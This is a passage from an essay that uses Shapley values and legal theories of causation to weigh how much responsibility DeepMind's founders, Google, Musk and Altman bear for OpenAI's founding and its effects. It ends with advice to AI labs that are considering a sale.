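The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a method in 1951 that does divide the total. In it, the parties join a project one at a time, and each gets whatever its arrival adds to the project's value. A party's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining.

Suppose that OpenAI needed its founders plus a threat from Google, and that either DeepMind or Google Brain would have been threatening enough. There are six possible orders:

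| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes OpenAI possible |
|---|---|
| Founders, DeepMind, Google Brain | DeepMind |
| Founders, Google Brain, DeepMind | Google Brain |
| DeepMind, founders, Google Brain | Founders |
| Google Brain, founders, DeepMind | Founders |
| DeepMind, Google Brain, founders | Founders |
| Google Brain, DeepMind, founders | Founders |

The founders make the difference in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. DeepMind and Google Brain get 1/6 each. Under the but-for test DeepMind would get nothing, because Google Brain could have replaced it. If OpenAI is worth −20, DeepMind's Shapley share is about −3.3, which reduces a record of +10 to about +6.7.

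Google Brain may not have been threatening enough, particularly for Musk. If OpenAI needed DeepMind as well as the founders, DeepMind's share is 1/2. If there is a 60% chance that DeepMind had a substitute and a 40% chance that it was necessary, its average share is 30% (0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2). The but-for rule would give it 40%, because under that rule DeepMind gets full credit when it was necessary, instead of splitting the credit with the founders.

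A serious weakness of the Shapley value is that it depends on how one groups the parties. In the table, the founders are a single party. If all eleven were necessary and each counts separately, DeepMind makes the difference only when all of them join before it and Google Brain joins last, so its share drops from 1/6 to 1/156, although DeepMind has done nothing differently. Sempere's example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders in India has the same problem. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten necessary agencies.

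The grouping matters even more for the people who sold DeepMind. Suppose the parties are OpenAI's founders, DeepMind's founders as sellers, and Google as buyer. If Google was threatening enough with only Google Brain, the sale never makes a difference, and the sellers' share is zero. If Google also needed DeepMind to be that threatening, all three parties were necessary, and each gets a third.

### Responsibility for other people's choices

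A person could accept all of this and still deny that DeepMind is responsible for OpenAI. Consequentialists judge an act by its consequences, including what it leads other people to do. If selling DeepMind made OpenAI more likely, they would count OpenAI's effects when judging the sale, no matter how many free choices other people made in between.

Many people find this too harsh. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that consequentialism makes people responsible for too much. *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility* interprets his objections as a constraint on every ethical theory: nobody should call an act right or wrong because of something the agent could not reasonably be responsible for. But the paper argues that consequentialists can accept this constraint if they also accept some surprising conclusions about what is right.

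The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a well-known account of where responsibility stops, which Moore summarises in three steps. First, a cause has to be necessary for its effect in some sense. Second, most necessary conditions are only background, such as the oxygen a fire needs, and only free, informed and voluntary human actions and freak coincidences count as causes. Third, if another such action or coincidence comes between a person's act and the harm, the earlier act also becomes background.

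For example, a man lights a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it because he enjoys explosions, and the guard dies. Under the usual legal doctrine, the first man did not cause the guard's death, even though he foresaw it.

Honoré defended this limit earlier, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* (2005). Without it, he argued, people would have to share their successes with everyone who made them possible. If a student passed an exam, her parents, her teachers and whoever paid her grant would have achieved the pass as much as she had. OpenAI's researchers would probably also be unhappy to hear that ChatGPT was partly DeepMind's achievement.

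#### The sellers

DeepMind's founders have a good defence under Hart and Honoré's account. They sold a company, and other people decided more than a year later to start another one. Those people had alternatives. Musk could have kept lobbying for regulation after his meeting with President Obama, or given more money to safety research.

The legal doctrine is stricter than this summary suggests. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later actor breaks the chain of causation only if the first person did not supply his motive. Musk says he founded OpenAI because he feared what Google would do with AI, and DeepMind's founders had added to that fear by selling to Google. The later actor usually also has to intend the harm or be reckless about it. Musk and Altman said they wanted to make AI safer. If they were sincere but mistaken, they don't clearly meet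 this condition, and their choice protects DeepMind from blame less than a malicious or reckless one would.

OpenAI's later decisions may be more clearly its own responsibility. When its leaders hurried out ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic, their motive had little to do with a sale in 2014. They also knew much more about the technology than anyone did when OpenAI began. A critic who considers the release reckless therefore has reason to blame those leaders rather than DeepMind.

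DeepMind's founders can also say that they did nothing wrong. Honoré points out that people who cause harm are legally liable only if the law forbids that kind of conduct or treats it as a source of liability. Selling a company is normally neither forbidden nor a source of liability. The founders had even asked for a safety board as a condition of the sale.

They could not have foreseen most of what followed either. Hassabis knew from their Skype call that Musk objected to the sale, so he could reasonably have guessed that Musk would support a competitor. It would have been much harder to guess that the competitor would release a popular chatbot before Google did. Even Musk thought at first that OpenAI was probably hopeless and compared its contest with DeepMind to "an ant against an elephant", according to Berger.

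Some legal theorists think that a person at fault should answer for the full extent of a harm, even if that extent was unforeseeable, as long as the law meant to prevent that type of harm. On this view, perhaps DeepMind's founders should have foreseen a rival and must answer for how successful it became. But this reasoning applies only to someone already at fault, so a critic would first have to show that selling to Google was careless.

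#### Google, Musk and Altman

Google is harder to excuse than the sellers. Larry Page had heard Musk's worries before the purchase, and Google controlled DeepMind afterwards. Google could have made the safety board work, which might have reassured people who distrusted Page. DeepMind's founders could only ask for this. Google also published the transformer, on which OpenAI built its GPT models. If responsibility for OpenAI includes helping it as well as provoking its founding, Google's share is much larger than the sellers'.

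Whether Google's part in OpenAI's history belongs in DeepMind's record depends on what "DeepMind" means. If we are judging Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, Page's decisions should count only as far as those three could have predicted or influenced them. The company now called Google DeepMind includes the former Google Brain, so its record might reasonably include Google Brain's part in OpenAI's history.

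Musk and Altman have the largest share of responsibility for OpenAI on almost any view. They chose to found it, knew what they were trying to build and recruited the people who could build it. But Musk left the board in 2018, before the Microsoft deal and ChatGPT, so he can use much the same defence as DeepMind's founders. In the CNBC interview he compared OpenAI to a charity that promised to save the Amazon rainforest and then became a lumber company. Altman can't use that defence for the later decisions, because he was running OpenAI when it made them.

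### The same rule for harms and benefits

In the same interview, Musk claimed credit for OpenAI's existence and disowned what it became. That could be fair if other people's later choices ended his responsibility, but then he also should not take credit for anything good OpenAI did after he left.

Anyone who blames DeepMind for OpenAI's harms also has to credit it with OpenAI's benefits, such as OpenAI's early alignment research and whatever OpenAI has done to keep Google from controlling AGI alone. Anthropic's effects count too, because its founders came from OpenAI. They include the good its safety research has done and the harm it has done by speeding up the race.

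Leaving out the benefits can change the verdict on DeepMind. Suppose OpenAI's harms are worth −30, its benefits +14 and Anthropic +4, for a total of −12. If DeepMind's own effect is +10 and the difference in chance is 0.5, its net record is 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = +4. A critic who counted only the harms would get 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −5. DeepMind's admirers can make the opposite mistake if they excuse it from blame for ChatGPT because OpenAI's founders were free to choose, but still give it credit for Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic is even further removed from the sale, since its founders made another free choice when they left OpenAI.

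According to Fortune, Musk said in April 2023 that DeepMind had once controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent, and that OpenAI had turned a "unipolar world" into a "bipolar" one. His figure is probably far too high, since Facebook, Google Brain and many universities also employed leading researchers. But if he was right about the change, and it made AI safer, the test has the strange result of crediting DeepMind for alarming people so much that they founded a competitor.

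Crediting DeepMind with OpenAI's benefits sounds absurd if credit means praise. Suppose a burglar breaks a window and accidentally lets out gas that would have killed the family inside. The burglary did more good than harm, but nobody owes him thanks. Similarly, DeepMind's net record could include benefits for which its founders deserve no praise. That record could also be poor without the founders deserving much blame. The consistency test therefore applies strictly to a net record and more loosely to praise and blame, which depend partly on what people intended and could foresee.

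A consistent critic would also have to look further back than DeepMind. If Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky was accurate, Yudkowsky helped bring both DeepMind and OpenAI into existence, and some of the blame he puts on OpenAI's founders belongs to him. Few people would go that far. Many legal theorists think responsibility fades with each causal step, and it is reasonable to stop somewhere. But a critic should not stop at DeepMind simply because it is the company he wants to criticise.

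It is also easy to count the same harm twice. The harm from Google DeepMind's rush to catch up after ChatGPT should be counted under DeepMind's own effect or under the value of OpenAI, but not both.

### Advice to a laboratory considering a sale

Founders who are thinking of selling an AI laboratory today need to know what is likely to happen if they sell and if they don't, not how to divide blame. If selling to a particular buyer would probably provoke others to found a dangerous rival, that is a reason not to sell, even if the rival's founders would be acting freely and would deserve all the blame.

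The Shapley value is also less useful for this decision. Sempere recommends it for decisions because people who each try to maximise their but-for impact can choose the wrong project. In one of his examples, twenty people can work together on a project worth 100 or separately on projects worth 10 each. The joint project requires all twenty, so each person can claim the full 100 and they all choose it, although they would have achieved 200 in total by working separately.

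But his argument works best when people make their choices together. Suppose Bob has already given $1,000 to the project that needs $2,000. Alice can complete it, which would do 15 units of good, or do 10 units elsewhere. Her Shapley share of Bob's project is only 7.5 units, so if she decides by Shapley shares, she will go elsewhere and the world will lose 5 units. A laboratory considering a sale is usually in Alice's position, because its competitors have already made many of their decisions, so it should compare the expected results of its own options.

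The sellers also had to rely on forecasts, because in January 2014 OpenAI's founding was only one possibility among many. Suppose a careful forecaster had then given a 20% chance of a rival like OpenAI if Google bought DeepMind and a 10% chance if it did not. With OpenAI valued at −20, the added risk would have lowered the sale's expected value by 2 units. Given a direct benefit of +3, the sale would have had an expected value of +1, even though it came out at −5 in hindsight. DeepMind's founders could therefore have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

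Founders today have less excuse for being surprised if a sale prompts someone to start a competitor, because they know what happened after DeepMind's sale. They should ask whether anyone who distrusts the buyer has the money and staff to do so. One more competitor would probably matter less now than OpenAI did in 2015, because several companies are already racing and starting another costs far more. A sale could now do more harm by giving one of the leading companies too large a lead.

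The sellers would have to make these estimates separately for each buyer and for staying independent. They should count a buyer's safety promises only as far as they could enforce them after the sale. For example, Google promised DeepMind's founders a safety board, which apparently met once.
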